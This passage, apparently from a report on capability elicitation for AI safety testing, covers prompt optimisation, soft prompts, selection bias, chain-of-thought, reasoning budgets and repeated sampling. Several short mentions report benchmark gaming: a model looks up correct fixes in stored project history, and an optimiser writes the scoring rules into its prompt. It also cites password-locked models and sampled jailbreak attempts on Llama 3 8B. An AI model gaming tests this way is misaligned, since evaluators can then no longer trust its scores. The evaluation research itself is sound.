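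An optimised prompt can also supply knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write code for a specialised AMD processor, and the optimiser could look up passages in technical manuals that matched the compiler's errors. Average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4.25% to 30.52%. This result is useful to an engineer, but the prompt contains part of a manual, so the score measures what GPT-4o can do with that information supplied. A tester who wants to attribute a capability to the model alone has to read the optimised prompt to see what knowledge it adds.

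A search can also exploit the conditions of the test. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that three optimisers raised exact-match scores by 21 to 34 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The new prompts made the model reason before answering. With a limit of 200 tokens, between 13.9% and 47.0% of replies ended before giving an answer. With 1,024 tokens, this problem disappeared and the scores rose further.

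### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used RL fine-tuning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 scored runs of the system on each task.

| Task | Seed prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
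| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims across documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts. It also works on closed models whose weights a tester cannot train, and it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%. But after 24,000 attempts, GRPO had gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, and it may just need more attempts. The results therefore don't show which method would score higher without a limit on attempts.

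Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including GEPA's first author, later gave RL a much longer run in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, and on a hard version of HoVer. On CodeIO, GEPA alone raised the score from 22.8% to 30.2%, while RL alone raised it to 41.4%. On the hard HoVer tasks, GEPA raised the score from 2.6% to 10.1%, and RL raised it to 19.7%. RL reached its CodeIO score after 1,100 training steps of 256 attempts each, or about 280,000 attempts in all, more than ten times the budget in the original comparison.

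Alternating the two methods did best, at 43.7% and 22.9%. Running GEPA first and then RL with the prompt held fixed gave almost the same result as RL alone. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as RL eventually learning the same things about the task that the prompt had supplied. For a tester with a small budget, prompt search raises scores faster than training, but it may level off well below what training can reach.

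*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) questions whether GEPA's gains come from its reflection. Any optimiser that tries many prompts and keeps the best will gain something from that alone, so Chen built a control that does little else. It gives a language model a few random solved examples, has it write a prompt, and keeps the prompt if it beats the best so far. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control and GEPA both averaged 61.14% over the same six tasks, and the control used 55% fewer attempts.

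Although the averages tied, GEPA led by six points on HotpotQA and the control led by five on HoVer. Chen had also extended the control's search on HoVer after a short run did poorly. With the short run's score, the control's average would have been about 59.6%. These are single runs, so neither average shows which method is better, but they suggest that much of GEPA's gain comes from simple selection.

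In Chen's rerun, Qwen3-8B scored 47.3% on AIME-2025 with an unoptimised prompt, compared with 27.3% in the original study. The 47.3% is also higher than the model scored in the original study with either GEPA or GRPO. The 20-point gap between the unoptimised scores must come from some other part of the set-up, and it is larger than any of the AIME gains in dispute.

Prompt search helps strong reasoning models less than weaker ones. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tried four families of optimiser, including GEPA, on a recent Qwen reasoning model and found no significant gain. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds and accepted no revisions. Yang and Li conclude that better prompts can repair errors of format and procedure but cannot supply missing knowledge or make up for replies cut short by the token limit. Some of their tests used only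 20 held-out examples, too few to detect a modest improvement. They did find one gain, for GPT-6 on financial analysis, partly because the optimiser worked out the scoring rules from its failures and wrote them into the prompt.

Models also differ in how much they improve with optimised prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models and found that a model's initial accuracy on chess puzzles was not enough to predict how much it would improve.

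### Soft prompts

All these methods search over text. A model, however, does not process words directly. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of such vectors, $v_1, \dots, v_m$, that a tester places in front of the question and adjusts by training. The training minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid v_1, \dots, v_m, x)$$

over a set of questions $x$ with good answers $y$. It changes only the vectors and leaves the model's weights alone. The result usually corresponds to no sequence of words.

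Soft prompts share features with both prompting and fine-tuning. Removing the vectors restores the original model exactly, as with an ordinary prompt. But the method needs a training set and access to the weights, as fine-tuning does, because the tester has to calculate how a small change in each number would affect the answer. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 81,920 adjustable values, about one for every 100,000 weights in a model with eight billion. A soft prompt therefore has far less room to store new facts than full fine-tuning does, but it can still carry some information from its training set.

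Soft prompts also fit a different threat model, because someone who can only type text into a company's interface cannot enter a vector that matches no word. Someone who holds the weights could enter one, but could also fine-tune the model. Yang and Li note that a text prompt can be reused on other models, whereas a soft prompt is tied to the model that produced it.

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

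Searching over prompts creates a statistical problem even when everything else works. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts on the same 100 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. Each score will differ from 50 by luck, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$ correct answers. If the errors are independent, the average score of the best prompt is roughly

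$$50 + 5\,m_{100} \approx 50 + 5 \times 2.51 \approx 62.5,$$

where $m_{100}$ is the average maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The tester would report an accuracy of about 62 to 63%, and an elicitation gap of more than 12 points, for a prompt that is no better than the others.

Testing the winning prompt on new questions removes the bias. The prompt won through luck on the first 100 questions, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next 100, so its expected score there is 50% again. One run on 100 questions is still noisy and could easily give 45% or 55%, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the tester chooses the prompt before running the new questions. A tester who runs the ten leading prompts on the new questions and reports the best score will get about 58%, because picking the best score again favours lucky prompts.

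Using more questions also reduces the bias. With 1,000 questions in the first round, the best of the 100 prompts would score about 54%. In practice the errors are also not independent, since a hard question is hard under most wordings. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With the original number of questions, a correlation of 0.75 would halve the bias, and the best prompt would appear to score about 56%.

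Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the effect on 36 real prompts for detecting toxic comments. They resampled the same questions for every prompt to preserve the correlations between the prompts' scores, and they looked at accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best prompt beat the seed by 1.9 percentage points, which is less than the average gain of 2.7 points that luck would have given the best prompt if none had been better than the seed.

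The same inflation appears in forecasting. In *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026), gains on the data that guided the prompt search were two to three times as large as gains on data the search had not used.

A score can also fall on new questions for reasons other than luck. In Chen's study, the control's best prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini got 96.7% on the IFBench validation questions and 51.5% on the test. The budget implies 20 candidates with 30 questions each, so by the calculation above luck would add only about 17 points. Most of the 45-point drop must therefore have another cause, probably that the validation questions were easier than the test questions or differed from them in some other way. A search can also fit its training tasks so closely that the prompt lowers scores on other tasks. *MAGE* (2026) reports a case with a small training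 set in which GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on the test, while the seed prompt scored 62.4%.

A prompt that works on held-out questions from one benchmark may not work on other models or benchmarks. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts with significant gains on one model and ran them on two others, and none of the gains held. But Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that revisions which help on one benchmark often fail on another. A tester who wants a model's best score should therefore repeat the search for each model and task.

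### When the search finds nothing

Prompt searches often return the prompt they started with. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), the prompt optimiser GEPA used about 8,000 scored answers to search for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did, but found none better than the original. This is evidence that no easy improvement was available to GEPA, but much weaker evidence that no better prompt exists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

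Different optimisers also fail at different rates on the same tasks. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared several on small budgets. GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of its 105 runs, and the paper's own optimiser did so in 13%. A tester who had used only GEPA would usually have concluded that the prompt could not be improved. In *MAGE*, OPRO never found a prompt that scored above the seed's 62.4%, although a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0% without any search.

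Prompt search builds on small improvements in score, so it works poorly when nearly every prompt scores zero. Detailed feedback can help. Tiwari and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, which almost never solved a path-finding puzzle, solved a few cases with early prompts from GEPA that drew on reports of where each path went wrong. But if a capability appears only after one particular string, as in models that researchers have locked with a password, a nearly correct string scores no better than any other wrong one.

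When several optimisers reach similar scores, it is less likely that an easy improvement remains, but they can all miss the same prompts because most of them rely on a language model to propose the wording. Training can then show how much performance the prompts failed to draw out. On the hard HoVer tasks, a tester who had stopped at GEPA's prompt would have reported 10.1% for Qwen3-8B, while RL reached 19.7% from the same starting weights. Neither result shows whether an undiscovered prompt would also have reached 19.7%.

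## Chain-of-thought prompting

The step-by-step prompt that beat everything OPRO found is an example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows its effect with a word problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved example that gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the same example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

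### Why written reasoning helps

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. A model with $L$ layers that answers immediately has to reach the answer in $L$ successive steps, however hard the problem is. If it first writes $T$ tokens of reasoning, each one takes another pass through the layers and can build on the tokens before it, so the model can carry out up to about $(T+1)L$ successive steps. The written reasoning also stores intermediate results. In the apple problem, the model had already written down the 3 when it came to add 6, so it did not have to subtract again.

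According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in a class called $TC^0$. This class is roughly the set of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input is. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is probably not one of them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes out $T$ steps can compute anything that a circuit of size $T$ can, and that the cup problem needs only a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps.

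A very short chain adds much less. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer still cannot determine in general whether one place can be reached from another in a network of one-way streets if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These proofs concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. But they do mean that a tight token limit can make a problem impossible for a model that would solve it with more tokens.

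Wei and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the written content. They had two large Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and the models did about as well as with no reasoning. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Dots give a model more passes but record no results for later passes to use. Newer models can benefit from the extra passes alone, however. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that meaningless filler, or repeating the problem, improves their performance on math problems even when they write no reasoning, which fits the gains from prompt repetition described earlier.

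### From worked examples to one sentence

The original method used few-shot prompting. Wei and colleagues wrote out the reasoning for eight example problems and used the same eight for nearly all their mathematical benchmarks. A table in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) lists results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method raised the largest PaLM model's score from 17.9% to 56.9%, and a majority vote over several sampled chains raised it to 74.4%. In the same table, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task scored 33%, or 55% with a verifier choosing among its answers.

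The gains from chain-of-thought prompting appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found that the reasoning was correct in 48.

Kojima and colleagues then showed that the worked examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the answer. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems.

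| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The added sentence contains no mathematics, so it clearly passes the test of reasonableness. A tester who asked only the questions without it would have missed most of what the model could do.

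Some of the other gains in that study depended on how the model gave its direct answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But random guessing would get about half right, so the 12.7% must reflect a problem with the answer's form. With a different phrase to extract the answer, the model scored 54.3% without the step-by-step prompt and 52.3% with it.

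### Which tasks gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% with direct answers.

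Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. When they separated planning a solution from carrying it out, written reasoning helped mostly with carrying it out. Having the model write a formal plan and passing it to a symbolic solver worked better than written reasoning, so a tester who wants to know what a model can do with tools should supply a solver.

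These results come from models that reasoned mainly when the prompt told them to. Developers train reasoning models to reason by default, so an explicit request adds little. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran the same prompts on ten multiple-choice datasets. For eight model configurations that did not reason by default, a step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%. For four that did, accuracy was 70.8% without the prompt and 70.7% with it.

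With a reasoning model, the tester sets a reasoning budget instead, as a maximum number of tokens or an effort level such as low, medium or high. Asking for a certain length in the prompt is unreliable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on GSM8K when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024.

### Testing with reasoning switched off

Testers switch reasoning off to find out what a model can do without it, or how much it adds. Preet and colleagues compare models with reasoning on and off, as do *ActuBench* (2026), which tests actuarial questions, and *FinRetrieval* (2026), which tests finding financial data with tools.

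| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonLab | GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| ReasonLab | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| ActuBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 98% |
| FinRetrieval | GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| FinRetrieval | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The gain depends on the model. The gain for Opus 4.6 is unusually large for *ActuBench*, where six pairs gained about 3.5 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points.

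A more basic difficulty is that a model may still reason when its reasoning is turned off. Preet and colleagues found in the logs that GPT-5 produced reasoning tokens on 18.2% of questions when they had requested none, so they left it out of the comparison. Models can also reason in the visible reply, which a count of hidden reasoning tokens would miss. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, still wrote explicit reasoning steps in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions.

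Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how spontaneous reasoning affects these gains. They obtained direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, the prompt asks for the final answer alone. For a forced answer, the tester starts the answer in the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. Of 20 published comparisons they reviewed, only four had constrained the direct answer at all.

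On competition mathematics, a chain-of-thought prompt raised the score of the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. The elicitation gap for the same model and questions therefore differs by a factor of about six, depending on the baseline. Reply length explains the difference, since 79% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens. If those replies score like chain-of-thought answers and the short ones score like forced answers, the prompt can raise the score only on the remaining 21% of questions. The predicted gain is then $(1-0.79) \times 16.0 \approx 3.4$ points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured.

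Stricter wording reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", the 29 open models in the study still gave long answers a third of the time. In about one in five pairs of models, which model gained more from reasoning depended on whether answers were requested or forced.

Whether answers were requested or forced even changed the apparent effect of few-shot prompting. On GSM8K, five examples that gave only answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when answers were requested but raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. Some of the harm that other studies attribute to few-shot examples may have the same cause.

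When Lei and colleagues forced four models to answer immediately, average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended mathematics, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple-choice questions, and from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions. A large drop is expected on open-ended problems because they offer no options to choose from. But some replies left the answer box empty or unclosed, and the scorer ignored any correction the model made afterwards, so the 32.8% may understate what these models can work out without writing out their reasoning.

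Ariel and colleagues point out that the latest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off. To get a direct answer from those models, the tester must request or force one, and forcing requires an interface that lets the tester write the start of the reply.

An agent with reasoning turned off can still try something, read the result and try again, so it may make more model calls to finish a task. In Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, on tasks it solved at every level. Running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much as running it at low effort.

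### How scores change with the budget

Once reasoning is on, a larger token budget often changes little on short questions. Preet and colleagues raised the cap from 1,024 to 8,192 reasoning tokens and gained between 0.5 and 2.1 points, depending on the model. The models used only 7% to 20% of the higher cap, so it rarely limited them. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 was already flat at 256 tokens. Accuracy never settled on AIME, a competition for strong school students, because some attempts failed to reach a conclusion at any budget.

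The effect of more reasoning also varies between models on the same task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used models to grade proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on which proofs should pass stayed at 84% with four times as much reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests judgement about the next step in long tasks, found no detectable gain between the lowest and highest reasoning settings for two GPT-5.6 models. But the 95% interval for one of them ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.0, so a useful improvement remains possible.

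In AISI's cybersecurity tests, described earlier, a much larger token budget let an agent complete much longer tasks, though that budget covered everything the agent wrote and did, not just its reasoning. A flat curve on exam questions is therefore no evidence that a small budget is enough for an agent.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which models perform worse when they reason for longer. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In its written reasoning, it tried to use the irrelevant numbers.

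DeepSeek-R1 fell further, from 70% to 30%, but that figure comes from a weaker comparison. Gema and colleagues sampled five replies to each question and ranked them by length, and a model may write more because it has already made a mistake. When they set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such decline. They also found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the effect seems to require questions that lead the model into the wrong kind of reasoning.

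Small drops in score at the highest effort setting are common and hard to interpret. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) report in *The Reasoning Tax* that between high and maximum effort, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, about three of its 198 questions, but gained 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a much larger set of expert questions. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues ran each task once per level. In their repeated runs on another benchmark, reversals occurred at about the rate expected by chance.

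Reasoning can also keep a model from answering in the required format. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt cut the share of Mistral-7B's replies in valid JSON (a structured data format) from 70.4% to 7.3% on the hardest level of a spatial task. The researchers attribute such losses to the reasoning using up a strict token limit. A tester can fix this by raising the limit or by asking for the formatted answer in a second prompt, as Kojima and colleagues did.

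A higher budget can also raise a score because the model looks up more answers instead of working them out. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, left the correct fixes in each project's stored history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. After they removed the history and restricted network access, its score at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

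### Which budget to use and report

A test of a model's maximum capability should include the largest token budget that its users, or the attackers the tester is worried about, could plausibly use. It should also include at least one smaller budget, because the largest does not always give the best score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, more tokens would probably raise it further, so the result is a loose lower bound. If the score has levelled off and few replies reach the limit, a larger budget alone is unlikely to help on that task. As with prompts, the tester should choose the best budget using practice questions, then score the model at that budget on new ones.

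Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at any effort level gives the model several attempts, so it is a different measurement from testing at a single level. Sun and colleagues tried a practical version that starts at the lowest level and moves up only when an answer fails a correctness check. This method matched or beat the highest effort level on every model and benchmark they tested, but it needs a reliable check, and part of the gain may come from the retries.

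Readers cannot tell from the name of an effort level how much a model reasoned. Testers should therefore report the token limit, the average number of tokens the model used and the share of replies that the limit cut short. For a score with reasoning off, they should also report whether they requested or forced the answers, and how many replies were long. Ariel and colleagues found that, on mathematics, a count over 50 questions was enough to estimate that share closely.

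## Best-of-N and repeated sampling

A tester can give a model more attempts at a question instead of more tokens for one attempt. In best-of-N sampling, the model answers the same question N times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ, and a selector (a program, a person or a model) picks one answer. The method needs no training examples or access to the weights, but it takes roughly N times as much compute as a single answer.

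Repeated sampling produces three scores that are easy to confuse. Single-attempt accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right with one sample. Coverage is the share for which at least one sample is right, even if no one could tell which. Accuracy after selection is the share for which the answer selected from the samples is right, so it can never exceed coverage.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, on the 164 short Python problems of HumanEval. With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7%. With 100 samples, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of problems, but reaching that rate requires already having the tests to identify the passing program. When the researchers instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token from the 100, it passed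 for 44.5% of problems.

### Estimating coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Chen and colleagues describe one problem that their model solved in 17% of samples and another that it solved in 0.5%. Ten attempts would solve the first about 84% of the time and the second about 5% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance of solving the second rises to 39%. Coverage on a benchmark is the average of pass@k over its problems.

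The tester doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate pass@k from samples. The standard method is to draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and the numerator counts the ways that include no correct answer. The result is the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain a success. If 3 of 100 answers are correct and $k$ is 10,

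$$1-\frac{\binom{97}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = 1-\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 27.3\%.$$

Putting the observed 3% into the first formula gives 26.3%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is too low on average. Pass@k rises steeply when $p$ is small and then flattens, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The bias is worst with few samples. If the true success rate is 3%, the true pass@10 is 26.3%, but the shortcut gives about 18% on average when the tester draws only ten answers. The estimator with binomial coefficients is right on average for any $n \geq k$.

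The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of the 100 has to be right. A tester who keeps the single-attempt temperature when sampling many times will understate coverage.

### Selecting an answer

For code, the selector can be a test suite, which runs each program and keeps one that passes. For formal mathematics, it can be a proof checker. Both evaluate each answer separately, so they can find a correct answer even if it appears only once in 10,000 samples.

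Most questions have no such check. The tester can instead use a reward model, which is trained to score answers, and keep the answer with the highest score. Another option is a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. Voting needs no second model, but it works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and not for essays. It also fails if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer appears in 20% of samples and a particular wrong answer in 30%, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

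The tester can also use the model to choose among its answers, either by asking it to compare them or by using the probabilities it gave them. Choosing by average log-probability per token improved Codex's results, but choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. The total penalises long answers, as it does in probability scoring.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) compared voting, a reward model and a combination of the two as ways to select an answer from repeated samples. On 128 competition problems from MATH, increasing the samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The success rate of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Many of the additional correct answers were too rare among the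 samples to win a vote, and the reward model didn't reliably pick them out either, though a better one might.

The right score for a safety tester depends on how well an attacker could pick out the working answers from a model's samples. Someone trying to break into a computer can run each attempted exploit and see whether it works, so coverage is close to what they could achieve. Accuracy after selection is a better guide for a long laboratory procedure, because a person following the model's instructions cannot try a thousand versions.

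### How coverage grows with more samples

*Large Language Monkeys* takes its name from the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce any given text. Ordinary sampling from a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts the model would solve every problem and coverage would reach 100%. Coverage is therefore informative only for a stated number of attempts that is practical to run.

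Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising with the number of samples. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with the best single-attempt score at the time of 43%. However, they used the benchmark's own tests to identify correct fixes, and a programmer facing a new bug would not usually have those tests.

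Sampling did not rescue every model. The eight models in the Pythia family solved no CodeContests problems at all, even with 10,000 samples each.

For most models and tasks, coverage $c$ roughly followed

$$\log c \approx -a k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. Near full coverage, $-\log c$ is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of $k$. This is puzzling, because on any single problem the chance of failure is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster.

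Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard problems. The model soon solves the easy ones, and after that the average depends on problems with a very small $p$. The table compares two imaginary benchmarks on which a model's single-attempt accuracy is 5%. Every problem on the first has a success rate of exactly 5%, while success rates on the second vary and many are close to zero.

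| Attempts | Coverage if every problem is at 5% | Coverage if rates vary around 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 97% |

In the last column, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually cuts the unsolved share by a factor of about three, which is how a power law behaves. In general, if the density of problems with success rate $p$ is close to $Cp^{b-1}$ for small $p$, the unsolved share at large $k$ is

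$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{b-1}\, dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp} p^{b-1}\, dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reaches the same result. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a benchmark without this tail of very hard problems should not show a power law. They found such a case in attempts to get forbidden answers out of Llama 3 8B. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, and the success rate rose faster than a power law would allow.

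These experiments used models that are now old, and SWE-bench is dated too. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from the same source as Lite, had reached 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. All the leading models it checked could reproduce some of the official fixes or problem texts from memory, and many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. About a third of the 138 had tests that rejected working fixes because they required details of one specific solution.

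When a model fails a question on every attempt, the question itself may be faulty. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempt 128 grade-school word problems 10,000 times each. It failed every attempt on only one problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

### Many short attempts or one long one

An agent can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on five benchmarks with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the average results at each benchmark's largest budget, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens. In the last column, each of the ten attempts gets a tenth of the tokens, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

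| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversation) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains are also the ones where users have no automatic way to pick out the good answer, so in practice they may miss much of the gain. The scoring in both columns is also generous, because the model could submit many answers within each attempt and McFadyen and colleagues credited the best one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, using a language model to select the answer recovered much of that loss on some of them.

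Splitting a token budget across ten attempts beat spending it on one only when each attempt had enough tokens to make progress. On HealthBench, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro they did so only at 23 million or more. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only twelve problems.

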